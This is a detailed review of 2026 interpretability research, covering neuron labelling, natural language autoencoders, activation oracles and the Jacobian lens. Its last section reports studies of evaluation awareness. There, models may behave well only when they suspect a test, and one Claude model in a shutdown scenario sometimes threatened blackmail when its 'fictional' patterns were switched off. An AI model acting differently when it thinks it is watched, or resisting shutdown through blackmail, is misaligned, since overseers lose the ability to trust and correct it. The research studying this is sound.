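The best-known polysemantic neuron, in Inception v1, fires on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, one of the researchers who made it famous, has since changed his mind. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that the tangles in this network came from its architecture and from weak tools, not from superposition.

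The main tool was feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image to make a neuron's activation as high as possible. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, the network's training images included so many cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur whatever the neuron was for. Cammarata's team kept the algorithm closer to the activations that real images produce, and also looked for images that lower the neuron's activation. The neuron then seemed to respond to V shapes, such as a fox's pointed face, a flame, the front of a car or the jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels lowered its activation.

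People can easily find something that cats and cars have in common after seeing a neuron fire on both, so the new description needs to predict the neuron's response to images other than those that suggested it. The flame and fireboat images provide this kind of evidence. A stronger test would measure how often the neuron fires on arbitrary V shapes and on cats seen from the side.

Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. He had thought this stored the car feature for later layers to recover, but now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which is true of dogs and cars in many photographs.

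The neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 had seemed almost entirely impossible to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car where the larger ones had several more specific neurons, but they did not mix unrelated concepts.

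In the most extreme case, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. A single "curves and loops" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. Under superposition, such a small layer would be expected to pack unrelated concepts into each neuron, so this is good evidence against superposition in that layer. It also shows that a neuron can become easier to label because it distinguishes less, since the label "curves and loops" doesn't need to specify an angle.

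### How a neuron acquires offshoots

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron learns during training to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

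Under superposition, a neuron responds to an almost arbitrary combination of things, so the combination tells a researcher very little. If the neuron formed by recursive generalization instead, it came to respond to each new thing for a reason, and someone who watched it develop could explain the whole set. Cammarata considers recursive generalization much less worrying, because researchers can then study the network directly without first training another model to untangle it.

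Each step can have a reason without the neuron having a short description. A reader who knows only the label "iy" would not expect the neuron to fire on "do it yourself". The reader needs the list of offshoots, or at least the path that leads to them, and the end of a long path may have nothing in common with its beginning. A few more words would close the gap in this case, so it is a communication artifact, but the original label was still incomplete.

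To estimate how common such neurons are in language models, Cammarata counts the two signs of a neuron's activation separately. In most current models, a neuron multiplies two quantities:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x})$$

Here **x** is the input to the MLP layer, and **g** and **u** are lists of learned weights. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU that stays near zero when its input is clearly negative, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor can make the activation *a* either positive or negative. The neuron then adds *a***w** to the residual stream, where **w** is a fixed output vector, so positive and negative activations push the model in opposite directions. Cammarata calls the two signs poles.

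In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. OpenAI's 2023 project, which he started, found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria all differ, so we can't tell how much of the change comes from each.

Cammarata treats his percentage as a rough guide, since it depends on what counts as one thing and on how far down the range of activations a researcher looks. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. These are clearly related to the ship, so he still counts the neuron as having one main function, but "the *Titanic*" poorly describes what makes it fire weakly.

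### How few neurons a prediction needs

A label for one neuron is more useful if a small number of neurons determine what the model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this with sentences such as "The parents …", where Llama 3.1 8B has to prefer "are" to "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on that choice, kept the top ones as a circuit, and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. Let *m* be the average gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. Then

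$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average activation. If the gap is 4.0 in the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else, in which case the same fraction should be close to zero. They call this second measure completeness, although a low value is the good one.

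About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, similar to the number of SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because the comparisons used the output of the MLP layer, where the neurons' contributions are already added together. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

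The test used four simple sentence patterns, each with 40 held-out pairs. In a more complicated case, where the model has to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the separate steps and could change the answer by changing those neurons' activations. So the neurons in these circuits affect the model's answers, but a circuit's small size doesn't show that a short phrase describes each neuron in it.

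In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of the many small MLPs, or experts, in a layer. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%.

If the loss had been 2.00, it would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen by about 6%. That is a small change given that most of the activations were removed, but it is an average over tokens. The average would rise by the same amount if 99 tokens in 100 were unaffected and the loss on the remaining one rose by 5.8, making the correct token about 330 times less likely. Weak activations could therefore matter a great deal in rare cases even if removing them barely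 changes the average loss.

The strongest published objection to the 92.2% figure is that it leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Goodfire left this expert's neurons untouched. When those neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the original 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

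The critique also repeats the test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises with model size in three other families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1. If each neuron had a perfect six-word label, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take about 1.7 million words. Accounts of narrow tasks would be much shorter, as the verb circuits show.

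The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed to respond to only a few kinds of token, but they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. If the tokens that reach an expert are already similar, its neurons will look more selective than they are. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and inneratom-ai warns that the result may not carry over because that model's router depends much less on which token it receives. inneratom-ai asked Goodfire to respond, but the post still had no comments at the start of December.

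### Grouping firings by what they do

Tigges and colleagues agree that the texts on which a neuron fires can look mixed, so they group its firings by their role in the model's computation. They trace which earlier neurons caused each firing and which later neurons use the result. Firings with similar causes and effects form a mode. In the simplest case, a neuron might fire on a French word and its English translation for the same reason and with the same effect, so both firings would belong to one mode.

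Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the model. One neuron, for instance, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. "Colorado" is enough to describe this neuron if we weight modes by their effect, but not if we count them equally. The same disagreement arose over the weak firings of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Weighting by effect is reasonable for someone who wants to know what the neuron usually does, but less useful for investigating a single output in which the rare mode was active.

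To label the neurons, the researchers used AI agents that can run experiments before they write a description. They tested the descriptions in several ways:

| Test | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron fires in a passage | 95% accuracy | Random text |
| Simulate its activation on each token | 73% of the restorable damage repaired | The model with the neuron removed |
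| Write text that activates it | Stronger firing than any on record | A corpus of 10 billion tokens |

The first result looks better than it is because the descriptions were tested against random text, which is as easy a contrast here as it was for OpenAI's labels. If a neuron fires only on Colorado, the description "US states" would do very well against random passages but much worse against passages about Utah and Nevada.

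Even for unrelated text, 95% accuracy may be too low to find a neuron's firings in practice. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 95% of the passages where the neuron fires and 95% of the others, and the neuron fires in 1 passage out of 100. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 and wrongly pick 495, so only 16% of the picks would be right. The real false alarm rate may be lower, because an overall accuracy of 95% doesn't show how the errors are divided between the two groups.

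The simulation test is harder to pass by luck, and says more about whether a description covers what the model uses. Researchers first remove a neuron and measure the damage to the model's predictions. A language model then reads the description and estimates the neuron's activation on every token, and the researchers put these estimates in place of the real activations. The score is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

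where *L* is the loss and the ceiling is the best result that the test allows. An error in the estimate costs little if the model hardly depends on the neuron at that token, and a lot if it does. That makes recovery a better measure than a correlation for the claim that descriptions capture what matters.

However, the 73% is a share of only the damage that the test could repair. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the test could repair at most 0.008 of that, a 73% recovery would repair 0.0058, or 58% of the total. The test also covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their effect in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their range, and that stronger activations are both more important to the model and easier to describe. So what remains unexplained includes the weak activations as well as the 27% of repairable damage that the descriptions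 failed to recover.

The last test shows that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, since text written from them can activate the neurons more strongly than anything found in 10 billion tokens. But the test can't detect what a description omits. A text full of references to Colorado could produce a record activation in the Colorado neuron even if the description left out the neuron's response to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, with more than one meaning.

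### The "John" neuron

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still do the same thing each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives an example from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron is active when the model answers a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and also when it names John as the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes "John" more likely.

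An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic or simply confusing from that description or from the two texts. "Adds John" is shorter and more informative about the neuron's effect, but it doesn't specify which of the many texts involving a John will activate it. A full description would need to include when the neuron activates, what effect it has, and the sign of its activation. The sign matters because this neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it contributes the opposite of its output vector, and someone who looked up the vector itself would get the effect wrong.

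Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate neurons' outputs into words. For each layer, the lens estimates how small changes in the activations affect what the model later outputs, and averages these estimates over many token positions. The result is a linear map that turns a neuron's output vector into a list of words. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

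This result is narrower than "99% of neurons have one meaning". A neuron can respond to any number of unrelated texts, as the "John" neuron does, without counting as an exception. The same would be true of a neuron that contributed one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because the two never occur at once.

The J-lens also limits what the study could find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced it to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and describes these as a small part of a much larger volume of processing. A neuron might also affect where later layers attend, which no list of words would show. The list can also be wrong. Anthropic has reported that some token positions add enough noise to corrupt the average, and has published a version of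 the lens that gives them less weight. The 1% figure is good evidence that neurons seldom mix unrelated words in their output, but weaker evidence that words describe all of that output.

Two other findings make neurons look more useful as units. When the researchers moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, so a label for the output doesn't usually depend on the layer. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. A reader couldn't identify the fact from any single label, but could at least get a rough idea of it from all the labels together.

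In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for practical tasks using short descriptions of what activates them and what they write, with no additional training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. Short descriptions were therefore good enough to find useful neurons, though the better results from trained classifiers suggest that the chosen neurons missed some of the relevant information.

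### Reactions to the argument

Much of the published criticism responds to Cammarata's essay and predates the two November studies. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes several researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and he thinks the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it significantly changes the overall outlook for interpretability.

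Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now that there are measurements, at least for a few models. Hilton's objection is compatible with most of Cammarata's claims, because a model's neurons could be readable even if hardly anyone has read them, or people could understand them individually without understanding how they work together. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, that the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

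Another objection is that the choice of text can make neurons look simple. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation should tell an investigator more about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt would. On ordinary text, a label such as "Colorado" may add little to the prompt. The post proposes using harder text, such as gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Such text is also closer to the situations in which safety researchers need to know what a model is doing. A neuron's description that is accurate on ordinary text might also be accurate on this harder text, but that isn't guaranteed.

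There is also older evidence that neurons can be worse units than directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the neurons of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, gave a less complete account of the network and were harder to interpret than its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than Inception v1 and may have similar faults. That would be worth testing by improving AlexNet's architecture in the same way. If he is right, its neurons should become clearer.

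### Neurons along a curve

Tigges and colleagues present clusters of neurons, directions and manifolds as what researchers might have had to study if single neurons had proved intractable. But a model can have both neurons with short descriptions and concepts that lie on curves, because each neuron can cover one stretch of a curve. For example, Inception v1 has ten curve detectors that respond to different angles. Each has an obvious label, and together they cover a range of angles.

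The months circle shows how this could work exactly. Suppose that four neurons prefer December, March, June and September, which lie at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° on the circle. For a month at angle *θ*, the neuron with preferred angle *φ* has the activation

$$a_\varphi = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\theta - \varphi)\big)$$

and adds that multiple of a unit vector pointing towards *φ*. January is at 30°, so the December neuron has an activation of 0.87 and the March neuron 0.50, while the other two are silent. Their outputs add up to (0.87, 0.50), which is January's position on the circle. The same four neurons reproduce all twelve months without error.

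"Months around December" accurately describes the first neuron, and the other three have equally good short descriptions. But a reader who knows only which neurons fired can't tell January from February, because both months activate the December and March neurons. January activates the December neuron at 0.87 and the March neuron at 0.50, while February does the reverse. If the reader also ignored the weaker activation in each pair, January would look like December and February like March. The relative strengths of several neurons therefore encode part of the position on a curve, and labels that describe only each neuron's strongest activations omit this information.

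Real neurons may not be this tidy, and a test that keeps the strongest 7.8% of activations might well keep both members of such a pair. The example shows only that clean neurons are no evidence against a circle. Llama's 28 addition neurons also support this, since the sums they help produce lie on circles. A label for each neuron would be useful, but predicting the model's answer would also require knowing how the neurons' outputs combine.

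Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests why the two kinds of evidence might come from different parts of a model. Linsefors expects well-trained models to compress many concepts into the residual stream, where space is scarcer, but not into the MLP neurons, where interference would create too much noise. This expectation is based partly on toy models and applies only to networks close to full capacity. If it is right, neuron labels could describe what enters the residual stream quite well, but researchers would still need other methods to read the mixture in the stream.

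## Translating activations into paragraphs of text

Researchers can have a language model describe a whole activation in prose, instead of labelling its parts one at a time. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does this, then converts the prose back into an activation. Researchers can compare the result with the original to measure how much of the activation the translation into words preserves. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three Claude models and several open ones.

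### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is a full copy. Its prompt asks for a description of an activation and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the numbers that would normally enter the network for that token with the activation, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a copy without the layers above the one under study. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus an offset turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

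If **h** is the original activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the reconstruction, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2$$

averaged over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write. Nothing in this loss requires the text to be true, or even readable. At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation from a later layer as input. The team therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This usually gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are guesses, since Claude saw only the text and not the activation.

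Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the verbalizer's current descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its earlier style. FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 during this training, with descriptions of up to about 500 tokens.

### What an FVE of 0.7 means

FVE compares the reconstruction's error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$:

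$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - R(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}\|^2}$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1. Suppose the mean of these activations has length 0.6. Guessing the mean every time gives a mean squared error of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which corresponds to a distance of 0.8. With an FVE of 0.7, the squared error is 0.3 × 0.64 ≈ 0.19, a distance of about 0.44. The description removes 70% of the squared error but only about 45% of the distance.

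FVE measures the share of the variation in activations that a description recovers, which can differ from the share of concepts it conveys. Suppose the topic of a text accounts for 70% of the variation, the month it mentions for 1%, and noise for 29%. A description that conveys only the topic can reach an FVE of 0.70, while one that conveys only the month can't exceed 0.01, even if the next word depends entirely on the month.

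A small share of variance can matter a lot. In their paper on the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's direction into a part made of patterns linked to single words and a remaining part. The first part had only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in the first part for a different sport brought that sport into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remaining part scaled to the same size. The 20–40% of variance that an NLA misses could include something equally important, or it could be mostly noise.

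The unexplained variance also doesn't show that words can't convey the missing information. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised FVE by about the same amount, so the final values depend partly on when training stopped. Some of the loss may also come from the limit on description length or from a reconstructor that makes poor use of a good description.

### Editing a planned rhyme

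To test whether the descriptions track something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already chosen its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original text *z* and the edited text *z*′ through the reconstructor. They added the difference to the model's activation at the line break, with a strength *α*:

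$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{R(z') - R(z)}{\|R(z') - R(z)\|}$$

When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended its lines with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". This is evidence that the words identify something that affects the output, but it provides little evidence about what the words miss, because the method leaves the rest of the activation in place.

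An appendix describes a stricter version, in which the edited reconstruction replaces the whole activation at the line break, which discards whatever the text failed to convey. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan. So in Haiku, the reconstruction preserved the planned rhyme, and the model could use it without the remainder of that activation. The Opus result is harder to interpret because its plan may be at another layer or spread over several tokens. Neither version measures how much worse the model predicts ordinary text when reconstructions replace its activations, which would be a better test of what the remainder does.

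### Checks for hidden codes

Because the two parts train together, they could develop a private code. For example, the order of the passages might carry information that a human reader wouldn't notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the descriptions and measuring the change in FVE. Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them and translating them into French caused only small drops, which didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions and compressing the text to two or three sentences caused large drops, but those changes also delete information.

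These results make a code in the exact wording or order unlikely, but they would not reveal a code in the content. If the verbalizer wrote "Portuguese fishing villages" whenever a text was about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor could learn the connection, and the code would still work after translation into French.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found codes of this kind in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace listings, where every fact is known. In all five standard training runs, the verbalizer wrote false statements that the reconstruction depended on. With a second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of these coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements kept their effect. Testing a large model's NLA with an independent reconstructor would therefore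 usefully supplement the paraphrasing checks.

### Reliable themes and invented details

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text that the model has just processed. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. The Alignment Forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about people or other entities, and 24% of claims about details.

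Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, so the researchers advise reading for repeated themes. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, descriptions had referred to Russian long before the answer began. Although many details in the individual descriptions were unreliable, the references to Russian led the team to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

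Dingeto used a released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B to test whether details contribute to the score at all. Dingeto changed one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. That is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But simple linear probes recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the general topic, so the text may contain many details that the activation at that layer does not.

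The most troubling result comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, which trained an NLA for the same Qwen model with a warm start on false summaries. Claude was told to write summaries that were related to each text but untrue in every statement. After reinforcement learning, this NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one with an ordinary warm start, even though an AI judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as true of the text. The ordinary NLA wasn't much better, with its rate of true claims falling from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

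One likely reason is that even the false summaries almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another NLA, trained on only the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. So most of the score in this small model may come from identifying the last word. Training also removes some useless material. In another experiment, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, and it disappeared within 100 training iterations. That sentence took up space without helping reconstruction, whereas a false statement may help or do no harm.

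The Opus NLA's descriptions contain far more true claims than those of these small NLAs, so the results may not apply to it. But its FVE is lower, at 0.61, so a higher FVE doesn't guarantee a more truthful description.

### A reader that already knows the model

The reconstructor begins as a copy of the model, so a description that is enough for it may not be enough for a person. If the verbalizer writes "August", the reconstructor can place the activation at August's position on the months circle because it has the same circle, but a person who reads "August" learns nothing about the circle. Likewise, if the description quotes the last word of the text, the reconstructor can process that word much as the original model did and recover a large part of the activation. A high FVE therefore shows that words can identify an activation to a reader with the same internal representations, not that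 they would explain it to anyone else.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related distinction between identifying a state and saying what it does. They imagine a description that mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the reconstruction score, and only an experiment on the model would show whether it is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they tested only claims about the input text, not about what the model is thinking.

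People can still learn something from these descriptions that they couldn't get from the prompt. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested verbalizers on models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon" or "ship", without saying it. The verbalizers had been trained only on the original versions of these models. On identical prompts that contained none of the secret words, the descriptions included the model's own word at 12–25% of token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the prompts were the same, the difference must have come from the activations. A human reader can also answer a question as simple as "What is the secret word?" from a single correct word.

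A harder test had an AI agent look for the hidden motive behind a model's strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent with an NLA but no access to the model's training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools.

### Activation oracles

An NLA's verbalizer describes an activation without being given a question, while an activation oracle answers a specific question about it, such as whether the model represents a statement as true. Like the verbalizer, the oracle is a copy of the model, with extra training on questions and answers. Being able to ask questions is convenient for someone who already has a suspicion, but a question can suggest an answer that isn't in the activation.

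Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that simply rewording the question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a response on electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the training questions, which often ask about details of a prompt that are hard to recover from the activations. This can teach the oracle to guess, or to reconstruct the prompt and answer from that. A study cited in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that about half of the free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check.

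An oracle should also be tested against simply questioning the model. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), Qwen3-8B gave fourteen details about the film *Her*, three of them wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as low-confidence, including two of the errors. Asking the model follow-up questions about its own answer worked about as well, though this is only one example.

An oracle's failure to mention a concept isn't evidence that the activation lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

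*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the answers easier to check by splitting the task in two. The method first reconstructs the source text from an activation, then has a separate model answer questions from the reconstruction, which a person can inspect. It recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest alternative, and details up to 9.3 points better. These scores measure what an activation retains of the text, not what the model has inferred from it.

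### Single words from the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to translate neurons' outputs, can also read whole activations. It produces a ranked list of single tokens, so it can't invent a story that connects them. For layer *ℓ*, Gurnee and colleagues calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_{\mathrm{final},\,t'}}{\partial\, \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

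Each entry in this matrix is the average effect, over 1,000 texts, of one number at token *t* on one number in the final layer at the same or a later token. Multiplying an activation by the matrix and then applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means the activation tends to make the model say that token, now or later.

The lens can reveal steps that never appear in the output. When a prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the middle layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

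Gurnee and colleagues found that about 25 word patterns are typically active at once and together account for no more than 10% of the variation in activations. NLAs recover 60–80%, but the two figures measure different things. The lens picks up only words the model is ready to output, while an NLA's text can also describe grammar, formatting or an unfinished list, which the model may represent without being about to name them.

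In another Anthropic experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. Asked what language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have had other information about the language that the swap did not change. "Spanish" would be a reasonable label for that information too, so the lens can miss things that have ordinary names.

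When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest word patterns, the model still did well at multiple-choice questions and at classifying sentiment, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. The patterns that the lens finds matter most when the model has to combine information internally. In an invited commentary, Neel Nanda reports an independent replication of some of the paper's findings on an open-weight model.

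The original lens is noisy, especially in the first third of the layers. A later version, the R-lens, improves readings there by calculating the effects differently. Anthropic's J++ lens, from October 2026, builds on the R-lens and gives noisy token positions less weight. It fits a separate matrix to each cluster of similar activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses another limit by scoring phrases that take up several tokens, though its method needs a list of candidate phrases.

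### Reading whether a model suspects a test

These tools are most prominently used to detect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test could behave differently in real use, and it may not mention its suspicion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a grader read the NLA's descriptions of activations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as aware of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, Anthropic reports awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, where the model never mentioned a test, and in 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The rate was below 1% for real conversations.

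These figures are hard to interpret as degrees of belief because a reference to a test at any one of 50 tokens is enough to count. If such references occurred independently at each token, a reference at only about 1 token in 290 would produce a rate of 16%. The researchers accept that the rule is arbitrary and recommend using the rates only for comparisons.

They also checked that the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards awareness and fell when they steered away, and it fell or stayed level when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. The objection seems fair, particularly as one of the descriptions counted as awareness said only that the text was consistent with SWE-bench's task format, which a model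 could recognise without believing it is being observed.

An experiment with the Jacobian lens gives stronger evidence that such representations affect behaviour. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never blackmailed the executive, and "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt. When researchers switched off these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The patterns seem to have contributed to its good behaviour, although the experiment doesn't show whether they represented "this is a test" or just "this story isn't real".

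If the descriptions don't mention suspicion of a test, that is weak evidence that the model suspects nothing. In Opus 4.6's blackmail test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it might be in a test. Even descriptions of tokens next to those statements didn't mention the suspicion. Torrielli and colleagues found that, in three of their four datasets, only 1–30% of positions had a description relevant to the problem they were looking for. An investigator who reads the descriptions at only a few positions could easily miss the problem.

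An investigator can ask an oracle directly whether a model believes it is being tested, but the wording of the question again affects the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks whether the model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then reverses the two options and averages the results, because an oracle's answers may be biased towards whichever option comes last.

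### Labelling features with a verbalizer

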